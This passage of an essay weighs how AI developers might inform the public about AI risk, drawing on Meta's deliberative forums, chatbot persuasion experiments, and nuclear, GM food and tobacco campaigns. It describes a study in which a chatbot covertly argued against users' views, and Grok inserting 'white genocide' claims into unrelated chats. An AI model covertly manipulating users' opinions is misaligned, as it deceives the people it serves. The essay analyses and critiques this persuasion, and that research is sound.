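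Unlike a company spokesman, Soares is a critic of the industry, so listeners had no reason to suspect him of promoting an AI product. He and Kestin studied their own event, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study.

### The forums that Meta sponsored

Among AI developers, Meta has come closest to sponsoring a trial of engagement. Since 2022 it has run what it calls Community Forums, most of them with Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University.

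In October 2023, Meta, the Stanford lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, held a weekend forum on how AI chatbots should behave (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, received background materials with arguments for and against 38 policy proposals. An advisory committee had vetted the materials. Participants discussed the proposals by video in small groups, while software managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet people to talk. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views.

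The forum had a control group of 1,108 people who only answered the two surveys. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which reanalyses the discussions, says that people were randomly assigned to the two groups. But only 39% of those invited to the discussions took part, while 74% of the control group finished the second survey. The people who gave up a weekend to attend were probably more interested in AI than those who stayed away, so the two groups no longer differed only by chance. Surveying everyone invited, including those who didn't attend, would have allowed a fairer comparison.

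The last two columns of the table show how much participants' opinions changed on a scale from 0 to 10, after subtracting the change in the control group.

| Country | Said AI has a positive impact, before and after | Chatbots may use past conversations without telling the user | Chatbots may use them if the user knows and can delete them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% → 81.7% | −1.15 | +0.57 |
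| Germany | 56.4% → 61.0% | −0.46 | +0.33 |
| Spain | 65.8% → 74.6% | −0.49 | +0.99 |
| United States | 49.8% → 54.4% | −0.60 | +0.51 |

(Both German figures in the last two columns could be chance.)

Participants in the Meta-sponsored forum became more positive about AI and less willing to let companies use their data without their knowledge. Meta makes its money from personal data, so the forum didn't simply move people toward views the company would like.

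The rise in positive views is less certain than the other results, because Chang and colleagues compared the two groups' changes only on the policy proposals. The control groups, which had no discussions, sometimes changed their minds too. In Germany, the control group became half a point less favourable to chatbots that are as humanlike as possible without the user knowing. Participants became 0.7 points less favourable, so most of their change can't be credited to the forum. Some of the rise in positive views of AI might also have happened without it.

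Meta followed this with a forum on AI agents in October 2024. It had 887 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of 1,033, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in a forum with 503 people from the United States and India. The lab's announcement, *People Shaping AI*, reports that outside academics and nonprofits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but more open to those uses if a person had to approve the final action. The announcement mentions no control group and gives no figure for how many people changed their minds.

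### Who chose the questions, and who acted on the answers

Meta chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. It also selects the topics, which it says should be significant, involve hard trade-offs and affect more than one product. The forums have covered how AI products should behave, for instance whether a chatbot may be offensive, have a romantic relationship with a user or remember past conversations. None of the 2023 proposals dealt with loss of control, catastrophic misuse, or whether and how fast companies should build more powerful systems.

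The forums therefore show that a company can sponsor a serious discussion with ordinary people and that their opinions on AI can change during it. But the forums don't measure how the public sees the risks of advanced AI.

Meta says the results inform its products and policies, and that this can take years. In its general account of the forums, updated in March 2026, Meta names one product change that came from them, a tool that detects speech automatically, which it offered to creators in virtual worlds after the forum on bullying there. It gives no comparable example from the AI forums. Meta published the results, so outsiders can check its decisions against them, but nothing obliges it to follow them. By contrast, the citizens' board in Slovic's nuclear example could shut the plant down.

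Given the sponsorship, a critic could also reasonably ask whether the Stanford lab would propose a forum on stopping a product. When the lab announced the 2025 forum's results, Fishkin said it was "building trust" as well as better technology. In July 2026 the lab hosted a symposium for industry leaders and experts, *Understanding AI Adoption*, on what drives people to adopt AI and what stops them. Neither the remark nor the symposium shows that a briefing was slanted, and independent groups checked the materials.

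The method doesn't require a company. In October 2025 the same lab asked 254 people to deliberate on proposals in Colorado's AI law, including the legal responsibilities of developers, and compared them with 340 controls. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* names no company sponsor. The Colorado law covers systems that make predictions and decisions about people, so this forum also left out catastrophic risk. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for a global citizens' assembly, independent of both the leading labs and national governments, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. Its members would discuss the danger itself, but developers would no longer lead the discussion.

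### Explaining AI risk through a chatbot

Developers already own chatbots that can answer each person's questions. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. A chatbot could do the labour-intensive part of engagement at very little cost per person, but its users would not meet other citizens or experts who disagree.

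Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a company could achieve this way. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, 3,160 of the voters were randomly divided into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view, while everyone else chatted about an unrelated topic.

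The open conversation shifted support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted it by 1 point, which could be chance. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the open effect was 0.36 standard deviations and the covert effect was 0.034.

A passing remark persuades people much less than a conversation about the subject. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, and 40% of users never saw a mention. Among people who received the argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity wasn't the only reason the effect was small.

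Users of the covert version found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it or recommend it. The chatbot also persuaded people in the open conversation, even though they recognised far more clearly that it was trying to.

A company that slipped its views on AI risk into unrelated conversations would therefore probably change few minds and annoy some of its customers. Openly offering a conversation about the subject would work better, but people would have to accept. If the conversation had the same 21-point effect on everyone who accepted, about one user in 20 would have to do so to move the average by one point. Those who accepted would probably already be interested in AI, whereas the paid participants in the experiment did not choose whether to have the conversation.

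It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from people being able to reply. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 5,198 people to a conversation with a chatbot, a three-minute video of a teacher, or an unrelated video. Both the chatbot and the teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that a state charges its own residents. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

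The video did as well as the conversation, and both lost a little over 40% of their effect. The chatbot used a model from 2024, and newer ones may be more persuasive. Still, the result is some evidence against the engagement model, or at least against the idea that a two-way exchange persuades better simply because it is two-way. Supporters could fairly reply that a chatbot instructed to win an argument isn't engaging in their sense, since nothing the user says can change its position.

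Neither experiment told people that an AI company wanted to persuade them, and neither was about AI. Chen and colleagues found that it made no difference whether the chatbot presented itself as a human or an AI, but a label naming a company with money at stake might make a difference. Regular use could help the company, because someone who distrusts its chief executive may still trust the chatbot that helps with their work every day. During the first four weeks of Velez and colleagues' study, users' trust in the new service rose slightly, and by more than their trust in AI generally.

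### When explaining becomes manipulation

That trust makes the idea worrying. The chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment argued against whatever the user believed, moving supporters of basic income away from the policy and opponents toward it. So the same method can push people in either direction, and a large change in opinion doesn't show that anyone understands the subject better. A developer could use the method to increase fear of AI when it wanted favorable regulation and to reduce that fear when it wanted customers.

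Secrecy is the clearest form of manipulation, because people can't discount an influence they don't know about. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed because the insertions were crude. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch subtler attempts by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political.

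Even when a company is open about what it is doing, it still chooses the arguments. A user who asks about extinction may hear only the evidence that suits the company, from a product that can continue the discussion indefinitely. Deliberative polling reduces this danger because outsiders vet the briefing and participants hear from experts who disagree.

*DeliberationBench* tests chatbots' influence by comparing how they change people's views with how deliberation changed participants' views in earlier polls. The influence is easier to defend if it moves people in the direction that balanced discussion would have. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* explains that the comparison uses four national polls with 2,460 people in total, on topics such as tax reform and fossil fuel emissions. Applying the test to advanced AI risk would first require a deliberative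 poll on that risk, which the company forums haven't run.

People will ask a developer's chatbot whether AI is dangerous, and an evasive answer may leave them as misinformed as a slanted one. Answering someone who has asked is easier to justify than raising the subject unprompted, especially if the chatbot says its maker has a stake in the question and sets out the strongest opposing case. The developer could also publish the instructions it gives the chatbot on this topic, so outsiders could compare them with its answers.

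## When other industries taught the public about their own risks

Most of the evidence so far comes from studies of a single text, a conversation or a weekend forum. A real campaign runs for months against organised opponents, and the public can ignore it. The nuclear industry ran one in Nevada, the seed company Monsanto ran one in Britain, and the cigarette maker Philip Morris ran one across the United States. Each was about a hazard of the sponsor's own business, and pollsters or researchers measured public opinion afterwards.

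### Nuclear waste in Nevada

In 1987 Congress left Yucca Mountain, a ridge about 100 miles north of Las Vegas, as the only candidate site for burying the country's most radioactive waste. The share of Nevadans who said they would vote against the repository rose from 69.4% in 1989 to 80.2% in March 1991, according to surveys reported in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Layman and Flynn, 1991). Opposition was closely linked to distrust of the Department of Energy, which ran the programme. Of those who doubted that the department would disclose accidents, 85–90% would vote no, compared with a third of the few who strongly trusted it to do so.

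In January 1991, the American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry group, began funding a campaign called the Nevada Initiative. *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste* (Stauber and Rampton, 1995), a hostile but detailed account, reports that Allen Keesler, the president of Florida Power, asked every utility with nuclear plants for a special contribution to the campaign on top of its trade association dues. The planners warned that countering years of free coverage of accidents like Chernobyl would cost tens of millions of dollars in Nevada alone.

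The television ads started in October 1991, narrated by Ron Vitto, a popular former sportscaster. In one, a train rammed a truck at high speed to show that the waste container on the truck would survive. In others, government scientists explained that the waste could not explode.

Three weeks later, pollsters working for the industry found that 72.4% of Nevadans had seen the ads. Fewer than 15% of those viewers said the ads had made them more supportive of the repository, and 32% said the ads had made them less supportive. Almost half didn't believe the ads. In the whole sample, 73.8% said they would vote against the repository, almost the same as before the campaign.

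Many of the 32% probably opposed the repository already and used the question to say how much they disliked the ads. If the ads had turned all of them against it, opposition should have grown by about 12 points across the state, but it didn't grow at all. Comparing the 73.8% with the 80.2% from March would suggest that the ads produced a gain of 6 points, but the two figures came from different pollsters. The industry's own comparison is safer, and it showed no effect.

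A few weeks after that poll, a utility executive leaked Keesler's confidential letter and the campaign's planning documents. Ed Davis, the council's vice-president, had testified that the ads were strictly meant "to inform and educate the public". In the documents, the planners called the ads "air cover" and wrote about hiring local reporters to present the industry's side to other journalists. State officials attacked the campaign for weeks. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys parodied each ad with a character called Ron Ditto, who traded his audience's respect "for much-needed dollars". A restaurant advertised its tomatoes by putting one through the same crash tests as the waste containers.

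The council gave up. In a university survey in June 1992, 3.3% of respondents said the ads had increased their trust in the repository programme, and almost 41% said they trusted it less. The survey came after the leak and the parodies as well as the ads, so nobody can say how much of the lost trust the ads caused.

In *The Nevada initiative*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1993) gave three reasons for the failure: the managers misunderstood what the dispute was about, they were caught secretly trying to manipulate public opinion, and they lacked the trust they needed to talk about risk. Distrust probably mattered more than the leak, because the ads had already failed to change votes before the documents leaked, and most Nevadans had distrusted the programme for years.

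The damage also reached the Department of Energy, which was blamed for a campaign that the utilities had paid for, though some of the department's own scientists had appeared in the ads. At hearings on how the department could regain public trust, participants kept bringing up the industry's public relations.

### Genetically modified food in Britain

Monsanto, which sold genetically modified (GM) soya, spent £1 million on newspaper advertising in Britain in the summer of 1998. The campaign began in early June, according to *counter spun* (Monbiot, 1998), a column critical of the company. In full-page ads headed "Food biotechnology is a matter of opinions", Monsanto invited readers to hear all the opinions, according to Reuters Events. It then gave its own, that GM crops would mean cheaper food, fewer pesticides and a cleaner environment.

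That November, Greenpeace obtained a private report on British opinion that the pollster Stan Greenberg had written for Monsanto. The company confirmed that it was genuine. Greenberg wrote that the collapse of public support had "overwhelmed" the campaign (McCarthy, 1998, *Public rejects genetically modified food*).

Accounts of the campaign differ on how much opinion changed because journalists took different starting figures from the research. Arthur's *It's hard to swallow* (1998) reported 44% opposed before the ads and 51% after. Farmers Weekly's *Document leak hits Monsanto* (1998) reported a rise from 35% to 51%, and BioWorld reported a rise from 38% to 51%. The table sorts the figures by question.

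| What people said | October 1997 | May 1998, before the ads | September 1998, after the ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food is unacceptable (McCarthy, quoting Greenberg) | 35% | 44% | 51% |
| GM food is unacceptable (BioWorld) | 38% | not given | 51% |
| Negative view of the term "genetic modification" (BioWorld) | 36% | 44% | 50% |

(McCarthy's quotation gives the dates only as "last year", "before the summer" and "now". The months come from BioWorld.)

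The 35% and 44% figures are consistent because Greenberg's firm asked the same question at different times. The 38% figure conflicts with the 35%, which is more likely to be right because McCarthy quotes Greenberg's own sentence and Farmers Weekly gives the same number. Mistakes are easier to make here because the question about the term "genetic modification" produced almost the same series of figures.

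Opposition was already rising before the ads ran, although Arthur's comparison makes it look as though they backfired. It rose by 9 points in the seven or so months before the ads, about 1.3 points a month. Four more months at that rate would have brought it to 49%, and the actual figure was 51%. Two polls of 1,000 people can differ by more than two points through chance alone. The ads failed to stop the rise, and there is no good evidence that they sped it up.

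Much else was going on. The Prince of Wales attacked GM food twice that year, and English Nature, the government's wildlife agency, wanted a three-year halt to commercial planting. People also remembered being told that mad cow disease (BSE) could not harm humans, before scientists found that it could. Greenberg thought the beef crisis had made the public lose confidence in scientists and regulators. In his earlier focus groups, telling people that British food safety agencies had approved the seed reduced support for it, according to edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops*. Focus groups are small, but the agencies' approval could only help if people trusted the agencies.

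Peter Melchett, who ran Greenpeace in Britain, later called the BSE explanation too Anglocentric, since people also rejected GM food in countries without the disease, such as Japan. Many shoppers and retailers also resented that American farmers and processors mixed GM soya with the ordinary crop, so British supermarkets couldn't offer customers a choice. Arthur argues that the ads increased this resentment by drawing attention to GM food that was already on the shelves. That is plausible, and it would mean the campaign made the issue more salient, though none of Greenberg's published figures measure salience.

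Monsanto's ads mainly targeted what its researchers called the "upper socio-economic segment", not ordinary shoppers. According to BioWorld, support did grow among MPs, civil servants and the "socio-economic elite", so the campaign may have worked on its intended audience. But companies like Monsanto also lobby such people directly, so the ads may have contributed little. The increased support did little to help Monsanto, because supermarkets depend on ordinary shoppers. The Iceland chain banned GM goods from its shelves and others followed. In February 1999 the Advertising Standards Authority ruled that the campaign had misled the public by implying that Britain had fully tested GM foods and found them safe.

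### "Think. Don't Smoke"

Philip Morris ran its "Think. Don't Smoke" television ads from 1998 to 2002. In them, teenagers explained why they had decided not to smoke. The company was spending more than $100 million a year on anti-smoking advertising, according to California Healthline's *Philip Morris Anti-Smoking Ads Do Not Work, Could Undermine Other Prevention Efforts*.

In February 2000 the American Legacy Foundation, which the tobacco companies' 1998 legal settlement with 46 states had created, launched a rival to Philip Morris's campaign, called "truth". Its ads showed rebellious teenagers confronting the industry with the number of people its product kills. Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich (2002) point out in *Getting to the Truth* that Philip Morris's ads left out both addiction and long-term illness.

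Farrelly and colleagues, who worked for the foundation, surveyed 3,439 people aged 12 to 17 by telephone just before "truth" started, and 6,233 later that year. By the second survey, 66% remembered a particular Philip Morris ad, but the ads appealed least to teenagers who already smoked or were open to smoking.

In a journal article on these surveys, the researchers reported that teenagers who had seen the Philip Morris ads were more likely to intend to smoke within a year. They were also less likely to believe that cigarette companies lie about health, according to The Communication Initiative's *Getting to the Truth*. California Healthline described the first result more strongly, as higher odds of starting to smoke, but the sentence that Lawrence Journal-World's *Philip Morris campaign against teen smoking backfires, study finds* quotes from the journal article is only about intentions.

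Carolyn Levy, who ran the Philip Morris campaign, had serious doubts about a study by the foundation that sponsored the rival ads. She said the company aired an ad only if more than 90% of test viewers agreed that it clearly communicated a "no smoking" message. But a teenager can understand that an ad says not to smoke without becoming less likely to smoke. In the foundation's surveys, 70–80% of young people thought the Philip Morris ads would probably or definitely make a friend decide against smoking, so viewers' opinions of an ad are a poor guide to its effect.

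*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) followed school pupils in seven communities through three yearly surveys, and 16,327 pupils completed all three. It compared pupils who said they had often seen a campaign with those who said they had rarely or never seen it, adjusting for factors such as friends who smoke and hours of television. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups.

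| Outcome by the last survey | Often saw "Think. Don't Smoke" | Often saw "truth" |
|---|---|---|
| Came to intend to smoke soon | 1.76 | 0.48 |
| Became open to smoking | no clear difference | 0.78 |
| Started smoking | no clear difference | 0.75 |
| Disapproves of people their age smoking (pupils at low risk of smoking) | 1.41 | 1.58 |

Suppose that 5% of the pupils who rarely saw the Philip Morris ads came to intend to smoke soon. An odds ratio of 1.76 would put the figure at about 8.5% among those who saw them often. (The 5% is invented.)

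This is weaker evidence of harm than it looks. The difference appeared on only one of five measures of intention, and not for smoking within the next year, the measure that had gone up in the 2002 article. Also, pupils who are becoming curious about cigarettes may be more likely to notice and remember ads about them. Davis and colleagues had a stronger design at first, with extra "truth" advertising in randomly chosen communities. But the extra ads barely changed how many pupils remembered the campaign, so the researchers compared individuals by what they recalled instead.

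In *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising on youth smoking-related beliefs*, Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006) studied about 103,000 pupils and found generally no benefit from tobacco companies' ads aimed at young people. The companies' ads aimed at parents were linked to lower perceived harm and more smoking among pupils in grades 10 and 12. Each additional viewing of a parent ad in the four months before the survey went with an odds ratio of 1.12 for smoking in the past 30 days. If 20% of pupils smoked, one more viewing would go with a rate of about 22%. Several viewings would go with a larger increase, but other differences between the pupils could also explain the link. Philip Morris dropped its youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", in September 2002 but kept its campaign for parents, as Myers (2002) noted in *Philip Morris' Termination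 of Ineffective 'Anti-Smoking' Ads Is Positive Step*.

Only an experiment can settle whether the ads caused any of this. Henriksen, Dauphinee and colleagues (2006), in *Industry sponsored anti-smoking ads and adolescent reactance*, randomly assigned 832 pupils at a Californian high school to watch five ads from tobacco companies, five from the American Legacy Foundation or five about drunk driving. The pupils' intention to smoke was the same in all three groups. With about 280 pupils in each, the researchers could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.24 standard deviations, and watching ads in one sitting may not have the same effect as seeing them on television for four years. Still, the result makes a large boomerang effect unlikely.

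The tobacco ads did improve pupils' opinion of tobacco companies, even though pupils rated them less favourably than the other anti-smoking ads. A separate study in 2009 found the same link among young people who remembered "Think. Don't Smoke", and their opinion of the companies kept improving after the ads went off the air, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. So the campaign's best-supported effect was on the company's image and had little to do with the danger of smoking.

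In Nevada, by contrast, trust fell. One explanation is that a cigarette company telling people not to smoke seems to speak against its own interest, while a power company calling its waste safe does not. The audiences also differed. Henriksen and colleagues studied pupils aged 14 to 17, while the Nevadans were adults who had been arguing about the repository for years.

### Cases where communication did better

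Public acceptance of nuclear power rose later. In the 2000s, supporters in Britain and the United States stopped arguing mainly about safety and presented nuclear power as a way to fight climate change and secure energy supplies. This slowly raised acceptance, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022), although people interviewed still doubted that experts truly understood the risks. The new message was probably not the only cause, because worry about climate change was growing anyway. But the rise in acceptance fits the finding that people's trust in an AI advance depends more on what they think it is good for than on how well they understand it. People may accept a technology for its benefits without changing their minds about its risks.

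The American nuclear industry also ran a more careful advertising programme than the one in Nevada. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it set up a council to improve its communication and tested all its ads. *How to Make Advertising about Nuclear Energy Effective* (Bisconti, 2021) presents this work as a source of lasting lessons, but Bisconti directed the research. Testing ads on viewers also does not measure how public opinion changed between the start and end of a campaign.

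The "truth" campaign is a stranger counterexample. Tobacco companies paid for it through the settlement, but they had no say in it, and much of it attacked them. Philip Morris controlled its own ads. Pupils who remembered seeing the "truth" ads often were less likely to start smoking, but this result has the same weakness as the one for Philip Morris, because it relies on pupils' memories. An AI company could fund public education on similar terms, though it is hard to imagine one volunteering to.

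### How much of this applies to AI

AI developers start with about as little trust as the managers of the Nevada repository had. In national surveys of the late 1980s, 68% of Americans disagreed that the Department of Energy could be trusted to disclose accidents promptly. In September 2026, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The survey questions differed, but if Slovic is right that lost trust returns slowly, a developer that ran reassuring ads about safety should expect something like the Nevada result.

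AI companies are also exposed to leaks. Private documents from both the nuclear industry and Monsanto ended up with their opponents, and in Nevada the documents contradicted what an executive had said in public. An AI company whose internal plan for a public course mentioned winning over voters would have the same problem, even if everything in the course were true.

The AI industry differs most from these others in its message. The nuclear industry and Monsanto told people not to worry, while some AI executives say that their technology might kill everyone. Philip Morris comes closest to that, though not very close. Its ads warned teenagers off a product that companies weren't supposed to sell them. It prepared to acknowledge that smoking causes lung cancer only in October 1999, according to California Healthline's *Philip Morris*, a year after those ads began. Tobacco companies made full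 admissions only under a court order, whereas AI executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction voluntarily. A judge ruled in 2006 that the tobacco companies had to tell the public how they had deceived it, and the television and newspaper ads began in November 2017, as described in *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

The failures in Nevada and Britain therefore provide little evidence about whether warnings from AI developers work. The tobacco research is more relevant, and it suggests that a warning can make its sponsor look responsible without changing how people see the danger. Three years of warnings have not made AI executives popular, so this benefit to the sponsor may not carry over to adults, or other things may be cancelling it out. A developer that measured only its reputation after a campaign could mistake a better reputation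 for better public understanding of the risks.

People also have their own experience of AI. Nevadans could not try out a waste repository, and Monsanto's soya helped farmers but gave shoppers no benefit they would notice. ChatGPT users can compare what its maker tells them with what it does for them every day. That may make a company's claims about benefits more convincing, but it may also make warnings of catastrophe less convincing to people who mostly use a chatbot to fix their emails.

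It was also fairly clear how an accurate campaign about nuclear waste or cigarettes should change people's views of the risks. Most scientists thought the repository's risks were acceptably small, and doctors knew that smoking kills. AI experts have no such agreement about how likely a catastrophe is.

Finally, Nevadans and British shoppers had institutions that could act on their opposition. Nevada withheld permits for the proposed nuclear waste site, and British supermarkets took genetically modified food off their shelves. People who fear AI have no obvious equivalent, and few of them treat it as a leading issue when they vote. A developer's campaign could fail as badly as Monsanto's did and do the company much less harm.

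## Advertising by AI companies and the groups they fund

AI companies have become large advertisers. Angelo (2026) reported in *Tech giants are shelling out up to $400K for AI evangelists* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had spent more than $10 million on ad slots at the February Super Bowl. Anthropic had tripled its communications team to about 80 people over several years, and OpenAI was also hiring. Some communications jobs in the field paid up to $400,000 a year. By the autumn, people and companies in the industry were also paying for election ads.

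Little of this advertising is about the risks of advanced AI. The clearest exception is a film Anthropic released in July 2026, though it deals mostly with other worries.

### Reach, effect and fading

How far a campaign moves public opinion depends on how many people see it, how much it moves those people, and how much of that has worn off by the time anyone asks:

change across the population = reach × effect among those reached × share of the effect that remains

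Suppose a company's film reaches 40% of adults and raises the share of viewers who think advanced AI is dangerous by 5 percentage points. Across all adults that is 0.40 × 5 = 2 points. If half of the effect fades each week, 1 point is left after one week and 0.5 after two. (The numbers are invented, and 5 points is generous.)

An ordinary poll could not detect the effect that remains. To reliably detect a change of half a percentage point on a question that splits the public evenly, a pollster would have to interview about 157,000 people before the campaign and another 157,000 afterwards.

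Companies can also overestimate how many people their ads reach. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a review of research on advertising and political campaigning, describes an experiment with more than a million and a half Yahoo users. A retailer wanted to advertise to a randomly chosen group of them, but only 64% of that group were ever shown an ad, because the rest never visited the pages where the ads ran. The chosen group spent 3% more at the retailer than the comparison group did, a difference that could be chance even with so many people.

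### The persuasion rate

Because reach varies so much, the change in a poll is a poor measure of how persuasive a message is. The persuasion rate corrects for this. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as:

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) ÷ (e_T − e_C) × 1 ÷ (1 − y_0)

Here y_T is the share of people who hold the view in the group the campaign targeted, and y_C is the share in a comparison group. The shares of each group that received the message are e_T and e_C, and y_0 is the share who would hold the view without the message.

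In the example, the campaign reached 40% of the population and raised the share of the whole population who thought advanced AI was dangerous by 2 percentage points. If half of the public already thought so before the campaign, only the other half could be persuaded. The persuasion rate is then 0.02 ÷ 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 10%.

A very persuasive message can move a poll only slightly if it reaches few people or if most of them already agree. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of letters that urge people to vote and raise turnout by 1 point. If the letters reached only 10% of voters, and 80% would have voted anyway, they persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted. In real experiments, this persuasion rate was 15.6% for door-to-door canvassing in New Haven and 1.0% for mailed cards with the same content.

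The formula measures only net movement, which is a weakness when viewers distrust the advertiser. If Anthropic's film convinced 9% of its viewers that AI was dangerous and convinced another 4% that the danger was hype, the net effect would still be 5 points and the rate would still be 10%. Movement in both directions is possible, since far more viewers in Nevada said the nuclear ads had put them off than said the ads had won them over.

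*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula often overstates how many people a message persuades. This can happen when the people an ad reaches differ from the public as a whole. If only 30% of the film's viewers had thought AI was dangerous beforehand, a 5-point gain among viewers would mean the film persuaded about 7% of the remaining 70%.

### What advertisements have achieved

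The best measurements of advertising come from American elections. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 presidential campaign ads during the 2016 election. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned a national sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people to watch campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked what they thought of the candidates. They ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people in total.

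The average ad moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The effects were about as small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attack ads and positive ones. It also made no clear difference whether the candidate's campaign or an outside group had sponsored the ad. (A later list of errata corrects eight errors, none of which changes these conclusions.)

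The shift of 0.05 points is about 1% of the width of the scale, compared with 6% to 13% in the experiments on AI headlines and articles. Americans had known Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton for decades, while many people have never thought much about losing control of AI, so an ad about AI may change opinions more. Reading an article in a survey also takes more attention than watching a commercial.

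Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, give some support to the idea that ads have more room to persuade people on unfamiliar subjects. They analysed 617 ads that 51 campaigns, all Democratic or left-leaning, tested with the company Swayable on more than 500,000 people. The average ad moved voting intentions by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race, 1.2 points in that year's less prominent races, and 2.3 points in the equivalent races of 2018. These effects were measured straight after viewing, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller ones in real campaigns.

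They also compared the ads' effects with common theories of what makes an ad persuasive, such as using ordinary people as messengers or provoking anger. The theories explained very little, and the features associated with successful ads in 2018 were not associated with success in 2020. But some ads worked about 50% better than average, so a campaign gains a lot by testing many versions and running the best one. Based on their simulations, a campaign should spend more than a tenth of its media budget on testing, which an AI company can easily afford.

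For a company that says it wants to inform people, public health advertising is a closer comparison than election advertising. In *Digital public health interventions at scale*, Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2023) pooled 819 randomised experiments on Facebook and Instagram ads for COVID-19 vaccination. The ads came from 376 campaigns by 174 organisations, cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. In each experiment, Meta withheld the ads from a random group of users, then surveyed some of them and some of the users who could see the ads.

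The share of favourable answers rose by 0.55 percentage points from 55.7%. People often cite this result as "about 1%", which is the gain relative to the starting level. If everyone in the advertising groups saw the ads, the persuasion rate was about 1.2%, far below the 10% in the invented example.

The largest gain on any question was in people's sense of knowing how to get vaccinated, which rose by 1.23 points. Athey and colleagues detected no average effect on willingness to be vaccinated, belief that the vaccines worked, or trust in the advertiser as a source. The ads therefore conveyed practical information better than they won trust, even though public health organisations had paid for them, and an AI company would probably do worse on trust.

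| Source | What the advertisers promoted | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Coppock and colleagues | Presidential candidates, 2016 | 0.7 points on voting intention (could be chance) |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Presidential candidates, 2020 | 0.8 points on voting intention |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Other candidates, 2020 | 1.2 points on voting intention |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Other candidates, 2018 | 2.3 points on voting intention |
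| Athey and colleagues | COVID-19 vaccination | 0.55 points on beliefs and attitudes |

Small effects can still be worth the money. The vaccine ads cost about $3.41 for each additional person who gave a favourable answer. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so an AI company paying the same rate could get a favourable answer from one more adult in a hundred for about $9 million. I doubt it would get that rate, because the vaccine campaigns ran worldwide and paid only about two cents per person reached, and American audiences cost more. The organisations were also asking people to believe something most of them already believed.

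Individual tests can also be misleading. With about 1,860 survey answers, a typical vaccine experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more, ten times the true average. In the 2016 election experiments, estimates for single ads ran from nearly −0.5 to +0.43 on the five-point scale, mostly because of chance. A company that tested one commercial on a thousand people could wrongly conclude that it had worked very well or backfired.

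Advertising can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026), in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, ran 48 quasi-experiments with Instagram ads aimed at people who don't follow the news. Quasi-experiments don't assign people to groups fully at random, so this evidence is weaker than that of Athey and colleagues. The ads covered climate change, vaccines, media literacy and elections. These topics have established facts to check answers against, as does the behaviour of current AI systems.

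### How long the effect lasts

The best-known test of whether the effects of advertising fade took place during Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas. The campaign let researchers randomly choose which media markets would get its television ads early and which late, and the researchers tracked voters' opinions with daily surveys. Perry's standing rose by 4.73 points in weeks when the ads aired, according to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. In the following week the effect was −0.17 points, close to zero.

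In other studies, persuasive effects faded more slowly. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* describes an experiment in which 2,588 people read one or three messages about climate change and then answered surveys for up to ten weeks. The table also includes the five-week result from Chen, Kalla and colleagues' experiment with a chatbot and a video.

| Message | Share of the effect left |
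|---|---|
| Texas television ads | About none after one week |
| One climate message | 32% after one week |
| Three climate messages | 83% after one week |
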